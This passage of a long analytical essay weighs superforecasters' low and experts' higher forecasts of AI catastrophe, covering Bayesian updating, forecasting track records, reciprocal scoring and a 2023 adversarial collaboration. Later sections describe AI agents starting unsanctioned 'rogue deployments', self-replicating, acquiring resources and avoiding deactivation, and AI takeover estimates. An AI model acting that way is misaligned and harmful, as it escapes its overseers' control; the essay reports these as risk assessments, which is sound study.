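| 1/10 | 9% | 90% | 1.1% | 50% |

A ratio of 1 is right if the superforecasters only processed public arguments, and did so no better than the reader, or if they would have given a low number whatever the facts. A commenter on the forum post *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, who admits to being biased, finds it suspicious that superforecasters give low percentages for every type of existential risk. This pattern would be a good reason for a ratio near 1 if it reflected a habit of forecasting low. But the risks may all be low, and superforecasters' forecasts of smaller AI disasters show no such habit.

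A ratio of 1/2 means the panel is twice as likely to give a low forecast in a safe world as in a dangerous one. A reader could reasonably believe this if they thought superforecasters weigh evidence somewhat better than the reader does, or that the reader might have made a mistake in interpreting the evidence that the panel avoided.

A ratio of 1/10 requires a much stronger assumption, that the 2022 panel would have foreseen a coming catastrophe about nine times in ten, using the same arguments that left the reader at a 10% probability. This would make sense if superforecasters had foreseen similar dangers decades ahead when well-read people had missed them. But they have no such record, and they underestimated AI progress even over three years. A ratio between 1/2 and 1 is easier to defend, unless their skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones better than anyone has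 shown.

Readers can use the last column to test whether they believe their own ratio. The possible updates have to average out to the starting estimate, so a reader who would drop to 1.1% on hearing a low number must also be willing to jump to 50% on hearing a higher one. Many people who find the low forecasts reassuring would probably have explained away high ones, perhaps by saying that the organisers chose the wrong people or that nobody can predict the year 2100. If so, their true ratio is close to 1, and the low number shouldn't reassure them either.

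The more a reader expected a low forecast, the less it can lower their estimate. Suppose a reader put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and was 95% sure that the superforecasters' forecast would be low. The low forecast would reduce the reader's estimate most if catastrophe were certain in the other 5% of cases. Those cases would account for 5 of the original 10 percentage points, leaving 5 points among the 95 in which the forecast is low, or about 5.3%. To be consistent, the reader can't go below that estimate on seeing the low forecast, however much they admire the panel.

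### Counting an argument twice

Suppose another reader starts with a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, then halves the odds, to 5.3%, after considering how hard it would be to kill people in deserts and forests and on remote islands. The reader then learns that superforecasters gave a very low median and halves the odds again, to 2.7%. If the superforecasters gave low numbers because they too thought extinction would be physically hard to cause, the reader has counted the same argument twice and should have stayed at 5.3%.

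The order in which a reader learns the forecast and its reasons makes no difference. A reader who hears the forecast first, moves their estimate to 5.3%, and then finds the argument behind the forecast in the rationales shouldn't update again for that argument. A forecast can reasonably stand in for arguments a reader has no time to read, but a reader who later reads them has to take back whatever part of the first update they account for.

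The XPT's teams had several reasons for their low numbers, including the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. A reader could ask what probability a sensible person who accepted those reasons would give. If the answer is about 0.4%, the reader has no reason to update further on the panel's 0.38%. If the answer is 3%, the forecasters may have had some other reason for going lower, and the reader can give the unexplained difference some weight.

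Relying on the overall number can also mean counting an argument that the reader has already rejected. A reader in 2026 may have concluded that the XPT's doubters were wrong about deep learning, yet still rely on a forecast that was low partly because of that doubt. The superforecasters' later answers, which assumed general AI by 2070, are more useful to this reader.

### The same test for worried experts

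Double counting is just as easy in the other direction. Suppose a reader is persuaded that advanced AI systems would seek power whatever their goals, and doubles the odds of a catastrophe, which raises its probability from 10% to 18%. The reader then learns that the XPT's AI experts gave a median forecast of 12%, takes this as further evidence of danger, and doubles the odds again, to a probability of 31%. If the experts were worried because of the same argument, the second doubling was a mistake.

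Self-selection among the experts may also keep their likelihood ratio close to 1. Private knowledge, for instance of unreleased AI systems, could raise it, as could the better judgement that may come from years of study. Both are plausible and could justify a somewhat higher estimate, but only if the reader has a reason to believe that the experts' numbers depend on such knowledge or judgement. The reader would need the same kind of reason to lower an estimate because of the superforecasters.

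### How far two informed readers moved

Carlsmith knew the arguments about as well as anyone when the superforecasters reviewed them and put the risk at 1%, compared with his 5%. He says he moved somewhat, but not heavily, toward their estimate. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on long-term questions. He also says he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

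Still, he did not think he could ignore the result. High forecasts from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so low ones had to make him at least a little less confident. He hadn't written down a prediction beforehand, but he thought he would have expected their forecasts to be lower than his own, which limited how much he had to learn from them. Markets and academic economists also did not seem to expect extreme growth from AI, and he said that all this together had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

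The blogger Scott Alexander found the XPT harder to dismiss. When the results came out in 2023, he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He felt he couldn't use his usual grounds for disagreeing with experts, because the tournament's participants understood probability and had good incentives. But he suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, was too little time to absorb them. He also worried that if he moved his published estimate toward the participants', people who consulted both could count the participants' view twice. As a compromise, he considered acting on their view while continuing to report his own.

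Alexander's estimate fell from 33% in 2023 to 20% in *My AI Opinions*, still far above the superforecasters'. The 20% is the chance he gives that the first AI systems humans cannot stop will want to eliminate humanity. This question differs slightly from the 2023 one, and he does not attribute the lower figure to the tournament. If the tournament had caused the whole change, it would have had a likelihood ratio of 1/2 for him, because his odds halved from 1:2 (33%) to 1:4 (20%).

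Alexander says he doesn't understand the techniques for making AI safe well enough to judge them, and would like to compensate by relying on other people's views. But he finds the most deeply involved safety researchers on one side and most ordinary AI experts, the public and common sense on the other. He gives the two camps about equal weight, so they cancel out and leave him with his own reading of the arguments, as Weatherson's account also would. He admits that this reading is not well informed, which makes it a weak tie-breaker. He also suspects that he may be attached to 20% partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

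## Does forecasting skill make the low estimates more credible?

For a reader who already knows the arguments, a superforecaster's estimate adds most if superforecasters weigh those arguments better than other people do. They have shown this skill on questions about politics and economics. Researchers can partly test whether it extends to AI and to distant dates, because some long-range forecasts from the last century and some of the XPT's forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

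### What the record covers

A typical question in the Good Judgment Project was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Forecasters began answering it that September. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed only the project's yes-or-no questions that stayed open for 180 days or less. Their main results concern forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known.

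Superforecasters have been tested on a wide range of subjects, but over a narrower range of time horizons. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 17 superforecasters and about 1,300 members of the public to predict Covid-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil prices less than a month ahead. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate on the study's main measure, even when compared with people who could win money for accuracy. They also spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for that paid group, so part of their advantage may have come from effort that anyone could make.

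### Less bias, more information, less noise

Satopää and colleagues divide forecasting accuracy into three parts, which they explain with an example. Forecasters give the probability that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times. Without any other information, the right answer is 25%.

- *Information* is evidence that bears on the outcome. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss can correctly say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail.
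- *Bias* is error in a consistent direction. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%.
- *Noise* is variation unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who hears the result of some other toss, and mistakes it for the first one, will also say 50% or 0%, but for no good reason.

Training, teamwork and picking out superforecasters all improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, and in each case most of the gain came from reducing noise. Consistency is probably the part of superforecasters' skill that carries over best to a question without feedback, because a careful person can be consistent about any subject. But it does little to support their low estimates of AI risk. In the model, noise spreads out a group's forecasts without moving the median. If the XPT's AI experts had been much noisier than the superforecasters but otherwise like them, the two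 groups' median forecasts of catastrophe should have been close, but they were not. A reader can still use a panel's median to correct random error in their own estimate, but they can use the experts' median for that too.

Better information helps less with forecasts about 2100. Satopää and colleagues found that allowing for differences in information between groups hardly improved their model's fit to the data. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of the results, teamwork adds information mainly when a question is about to close and reduces bias earlier, up to 60 days before closing. Most of what will determine whether AI causes a catastrophe, such as the systems themselves and the laws that govern them, did not exist in 2022, so forecasters could not have found it then.

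That leaves bias. Satopää and colleagues arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 20% of the time. Teams of ordinary forecasters with training expected too much change, while superforecasters expected slightly too little. If noise is left aside, the model's estimates imply that the teams would give such changes an average probability of about 27% and the superforecasters about 18%. (The teams' bias is uncertain, and could be close to zero.)

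An AI catastrophe would also be a change from the status quo, so superforecasters might be right to give it a lower probability than other people do. But their sense of how often things change comes from political and economic questions whose answers they learned within months. That sense would mislead them in a field where change comes faster than in politics. Nobody can tell from the 2.13% alone whether this happened. Satopää and colleagues point out that separating bias from noise requires forecasts of many events and is arguably impossible for one.

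### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Few old forecasts can show how well forecasting skill holds up over decades. Open Philanthropy found that many were too vague to score, and the data needed to check others no longer exist. An exception is a set of forecasts that Tetlock collected from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997, long before the term "superforecaster" existed. He asked how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

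*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. According to a follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, if one picks at random a country that went nuclear and one that did not, the specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the higher probability to the one that went nuclear 97% of the time. The figure was 89% for generalists, and guessing would achieve 50%. The specialists' lead grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

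So generalists can be quite good at long-range forecasting. But these results give no reason to prefer them to specialists on a technical subject, and specialists did better on nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether AI risk is more like the spread of nuclear weapons, where technical knowledge helped, or like border changes, where it did not.

The score also measures only how well people ranked countries. If the specialists had divided every probability by ten, they would still have scored 97%. The XPT's two groups disagree about whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is nearer 2% or 12%, and skill at ranking doesn't show which level is right. The questions were fairly easy too. Tetlock and colleagues point out that Pakistan was obviously more likely to build a bomb than Ireland. They list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses.

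Their paper suggests another test, which doesn't require waiting for an outcome. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, but people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. In the XPT, the superforecasters' medians for AI catastrophe imply a risk of about 0.036% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.028% after that. The experts' medians imply 0.23% and then 0.15%. Both groups seem to have expected AI to become less dangerous per year in the second half of the century, when it would be most capable. They may have expected safeguards to improve, or they may have raised their answers too little for the longer period. If they raised them too little, both figures for 2100 are too low. The superforecasters' medians for extinction show the opposite pattern, with the yearly risk rising almost fivefold after 2050.

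### How the XPT's own forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had been answered (the total presumably counts each date within the tournament's 59 questions separately). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best group and the worst was only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between 50th and 57th place in a field of 100, and was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

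However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. On such questions, someone who always predicts little change will look skilled until something unusual happens, so a good score is weak evidence that a forecaster would foresee a rare disaster.

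The two groups nearly tied overall, but the gap between them varied by subject. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. The price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. That year, 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide were captured from the air, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

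Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
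| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results reflect the same general advance in language models, so they are far from independent. Treated as a single surprise, they give the experts' view of AI progress a modest advantage over the superforecasters', about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. Even the experts had given each result less than a 50% chance.

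The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which helped their accuracy on climate technology but hurt it on AI. Their lower estimate of AI risk fits the same pattern, so it may reflect a general expectation of slow change as well as their reading of the arguments about AI.

Superforecasters were slow to correct their underestimates of AI progress, even though they are supposed to be good at learning from their mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and at first both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

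The Institute also checked whether the more accurate XPT participants gave higher or lower estimates of various risks by 2100. It divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If good judgement led people to low estimates, the best forecasters in the tournament should have tended to give them, but their estimates tended to be neither lower nor higher than other participants'. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the analysis could have missed a weak relationship.

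### Does being wrong about progress mean being wrong about danger?

Critics of the low estimates can now argue that people who badly misjudged AI's progress have probably misjudged its danger too. Defenders usually reply that these are separate questions, because a person can underestimate how soon AI will solve olympiad problems and still be right that governments would contain a dangerous AI.

There is good evidence for the reply. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference between their short-run forecasts. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance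 that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks that differing views on how quickly society would absorb the technology may be a key reason the groups disagree about risk.

The two questions are not fully separate, because an estimate of danger by 2100 includes a guess about when dangerous AI will arrive. But most of the gap between the groups remained when the organisers asked both to assume general AI by 2070. That gap depends on what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, and no question that has closed so far tests either group's ability to predict those things.

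The superforecasters' failures on AI progress weaken the reason for trusting their estimate of danger, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong. The case for deferring to superforecasters depends on their skill carrying over to a new subject, and they did worse than the specialists on the part of this subject that anyone has been able to check.

The same test should apply to worried forecasters. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Three quarters of them thought there was a more than 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. As a group, they predicted technical benchmark results well. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They underestimated progress in computer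 security, where they expected AI to score 62% on a set of hacking tasks and it reached 82%.

If the superforecasters' wrong forecasts of progress discredited their low estimates of catastrophe, the worried group's good forecasts would support its high ones. Neither conclusion follows if progress and danger are separate questions. The worried group also did worse at predicting how the world would react. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true figure, and they expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned. Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on judgements of how society will react, and there is little sign that either group is especially good at making them.

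### Rewarding people for predicting one another

The XPT's reciprocal scoring offers another way to look for skill on questions about 2100. In the design that Karger and Monrad's team proposed in 2021, it works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each person researches the question and predicts the median answer of the other team.
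3. The organisers compare each prediction with that median. The smaller the squared difference, the larger the prize.
4. They can pay within days, even if the event itself is decades away.

The hope is that people will end up reporting what they believe. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly has no better guide to its answer than their own best estimate. The paper expresses this with a formula for how satisfied a forecaster will be:

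U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e)

Here f is the forecast, θ is the truth, m is the average of everyone else's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. The weight α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is set by the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's expectations of θ and m. If everyone's information is unbiased, each forecaster's best guess of θ is also their best guess of m, so they submit that guess.

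This can fail in several ways. Three people asked how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century could all say zero without doing any work and match perfectly. The paper shows that this is no longer a stable outcome if everyone knows that at least one participant always makes a serious effort. A forecaster with private information may also leave it out, expecting the other team not to have it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

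A shared bias is harder to deal with because the scores will not show it. If common evidence and habits lead everyone in a group to underestimate a risk by the same factor, they will still predict one another well and collect their prizes. One reply is that people with strong records are unlikely to be biased, but those records come from questions that closed within months. *Reciprocal Scoring* tested the method on such questions too. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on the main measure as people paid for predicting the truth, and both groups did better than people who were not paid for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* still advises treating scores of this kind "warily, as imperfect proxies" for accuracy.

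The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's answers, as measured by their reciprocal scores, also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% in the top fifth by reciprocal score, compared with 0.38% overall. Someone who takes these scores as a sign of good judgement could conclude that even 0.38% is too high.

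But a person can score well by resembling the people they have to predict. Superforecasters share training, habits and an online community, so one who assumes that the others think as they do will often predict them correctly, whether or not the group is right about AI. The assumption would help less in predicting the experts, and people who are very worried about AI can lose points by making it. In the journal account of the XPT, Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Misjudging other participants is a different mistake from misjudging AI.

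The scoring method can also favour low guesses. If organisers score guesses by the squared difference from the expert median in percentage points, and that median is 3%, a guess of 0% is three points off, while a guess of 10% is seven points off and gets a penalty more than five times as large. Guesses can't go below zero, so a guess that is too low can't miss a small median by much.

Skill at predicting other people's answers does not always go with low estimates. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether computers could have experiences, compared participants' success in predicting their peers with their other answers. Of about 50 correlations, only four were statistically significant, and none were after correcting for the number of tests. Asking people to predict one another therefore doesn't automatically produce the link between skill and low estimates seen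 in the XPT. That link could come from better judgement about risk or from how opinion about AI happened to divide in that tournament, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Skilled forecasters who gave higher numbers

Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates. In 2022, Samotsvety, a small team with a winning record in online forecasting competitions, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would take over by 2100. The estimate assumes that no other catastrophe happens before the arrival of AI systems of the kind Carlsmith describes, which can plan and understand what power would do for them.

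The XPT's 2.13% estimate is for an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, whereas an AI takeover might kill nobody. This difference could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Both numbers can be right only if fewer than about one in twelve takeovers would cause deaths on that scale, which is an unusually hopeful view for someone who thinks a takeover is likely.

Samotsvety's members had close ties to the effective altruism movement, so their estimate raises the same doubt about self-selection as the XPT experts' estimate. Setting it aside for that reason while ignoring who chose to join the XPT would be unfair. Several of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report also put the risk well above the XPT superforecasters' median, and the estimates from the AI models behind AIRO are well above it too.

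### Which group to trust, and what 2030 will settle

Rodriguez asked Karger whether he would give more weight to the XPT's superforecasters or its experts, and he did not choose. He said superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but if AI is changing the world quickly, people at the frontier of the field may understand it better. He also objected to averaging the two groups' estimates, because the truth could lie above or below both. He advised working through a decision with each group's number. If the answer is the same, it doesn't matter who is right, and if it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident in the decision.

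Before the scoring, Karger expected muddled results, with experts perhaps doing better on AI, and this is roughly what happened. The next large batch of XPT questions closes in 2030 and covers the arrival of advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of people in work in rich countries, global temperature, clean energy, health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

One of these questions is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.1 to 1, since both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

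The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will be much less informative. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance of no AI catastrophe by then, and the experts gave 99.65%. If none occurs, a reader deciding between the two groups should shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by about a third of one percent.

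## Why did the two groups barely move each other?

Short-run accuracy doesn't settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were right about AI catastrophe. The XPT gave the two groups four months to debate the question, but Karger and colleagues report that neither materially changed the other's views.

It seems odd that two groups of careful people could discuss the same public evidence for so long and still disagree so much. Perhaps the superforecasters heard the best case for worry and found it weak, which would support their low estimates. Or perhaps hardly anyone in the tournament had the time or knowledge to make that case well. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

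### The 2023 follow-up

The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved these worried experts.

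Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view.

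Everyone estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
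| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

The gap between the medians narrowed by about a fifth, but little of that change can be traced to the sceptics' arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited political responses to AI risk, since GPT-4 had just come out and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

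The groups also disagreed about disasters that leave many survivors. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

### How the study scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers and participants proposed about 250, mostly about events that could happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, since the two catastrophe estimates, weighted by the chances that the event does or doesn't happen, must average to the participant's current estimate.

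A useful crux must be reasonably likely to happen as well as important. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected the answer to barely change their estimate. In the study, the *value of information* is how much one person expects an answer to change their estimate, and the *value of discrimination* is how much an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

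The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The question was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median result, using the pseudonyms Blake and Yael for the two participants.

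| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The calculation needs a single probability for the finding. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460. The geometric mean of the two is 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

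0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. If p and q are the two people's probabilities, their disagreement is

D = (p − q) × ln[p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)]

D is the sum of what each person would expect to gain, in logarithmic score, by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. For Blake and Yael, D is 1.135 now, and would be 1.603 if evaluators find the capabilities and 0.923 if they don't. The weighted average of the last two is 1.074, about 5.35% less than now before rounding. Reducing the pair's 22.7-point gap by 5.35% leaves 21.5 points. By either method, the best crux in the study should close only about a twentieth of the gap.

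The expected narrowing comes entirely from the case in which evaluators don't find the capabilities. Yael would then become less worried, while Blake's view would barely change. If evaluators did find them, the gap would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

The cruxes scored so low partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%, so even open-minded sceptics had little room to expect a change of mind. The organisers also didn't ask what participants would believe if several of the events happened together, a combination that might matter more than any single event.

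The conditional forecasts may not be reliable. When the worried participants spent ten minutes considering how two escalating disasters would change their forecasts, their median estimate of existential catastrophe rose to 37%. When they spent an hour, it fell to 17%, lower than their unconditional estimate. They also tended to say that particular new policies would not change their estimates much, yet some lowered their estimates during the study because politicians were paying more attention.

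Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate after learning that the US economy had grown by at least 4% a year until 2030, or that the government had begun to require testing of AI systems before deployment.

### Where the best crux stands in late 2026

The question about dangerous capabilities has four years left. The most relevant evidence is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, which examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's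 *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, repeats the conclusion about small deployments.

This falls short of the crux, which requires a finding that models can effectively acquire resources and avoid deactivation. But it is closer than the sceptics expected. In 2023 the median sceptic gave that finding a 1% chance by 2030, compared with 25% for the median worried participant. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

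People may still disagree about whether the crux has been met. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary commented that one of the criteria was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers to satisfy. The evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR let companies leave the 2026 exercise silently and redact information, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. If evaluators haven't found that the crux has been met by 2030, that will be less reassuring than if they had a right to inspect.

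Even if evaluators clearly found that an AI was dangerous, participants would still disagree. The median sceptic said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. Some worried participants would become more worried because dangerous AI had come sooner than they expected, while others would become less worried because evaluators had caught the danger in time to act.

### What they agreed on

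Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100. They also gave similar chances of severe harm within a thousand years, where severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. But the sceptics thought most of that risk lay after this century.

| When AI first does severe harm | Sceptics | Worried |
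|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

The sceptics' 7.6% for this century is about sixty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. Anyone who cites the 0.12% to show that AI will probably turn out well is relying on the answer to a much narrower question. On one outcome the sceptics were more pessimistic, giving a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI will cause a large fall in wellbeing by 2100, compared with the worried group's 2%. The groups were furthest apart on whether AI will intentionally cause human extinction by then. The sceptics' median was 0.02% and the worried group's was 12%.

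The two groups also meant different things by powerful AI. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three sceptics said it never would. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, and that machines would master physical work more slowly than mental work. They also gave a 20% chance that someone will develop powerful AI by 2100 but it won't be widely deployed, for example because it costs too much. The worried group gave this a 4% chance.

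The same disagreement appeared in their forecasts of economic growth. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower figure than every worried participant. The participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was on the way.

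*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The Institute's study gave both groups the same definitions. Moral differences probably don't explain the gap either, since several sceptics considered even a 1% risk far too high. Little of the gap comes from facts that participants expected to learn by 2030. That leaves mainly causal questions, such as what goals a very capable AI would develop and whether people could stop it.

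### Did they hear each other's arguments?

Peter McCluskey's account of the XPT makes its failure to produce agreement less surprising. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could see recent advances as hype, and he was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". He also didn't notice anyone in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird, another participant, saw teams post fewer comments and messages as the months passed.

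If McCluskey is right, the XPT's superforecasters may have rejected a case for worry that nobody had properly made to them. The 2023 study fixed much of this by allowing more time, holding moderated calls and including experts recommended by people worried about AI, but the groups still hardly moved. By the end, participants could also describe the other side's best arguments well. The sceptics listed the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of controlling an AI's goals and the pressure on companies to be careless as reasons for worry. The worried participants listed the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence as reasons for doubt.

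Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list an argument's main points without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. The worried participants also put in fewer than half as many hours as the sceptics.

The more serious objection is that the organisers chose the sceptics for being sceptical. All eleven had spent months in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%. A superforecaster persuaded by the arguments in 2022 could not have joined their group. So it would be misleading to say that superforecasters in general studied the case for 80 hours and stayed near 0.1%.

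The sceptics' failure to move is still some evidence for optimism, because they could have gone from 0.1% to 1% or 2% and remained sceptics, but most did not. The XPT's 89 superforecasters, who were not chosen for scepticism, did not move much either. But the XPT's debate on AI was thin, and the follow-up's sceptics were chosen for their views, so neither study shows how typical superforecasters would respond to a thorough debate. Open Philanthropy's review of Carlsmith's report came closer to testing this. The superforecasters there raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1%, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the meantime.

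Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many of those scholars could at least run an experiment together, whereas the Institute's participants had no experiment that could settle what AI will do by 2100.

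### Different starting points

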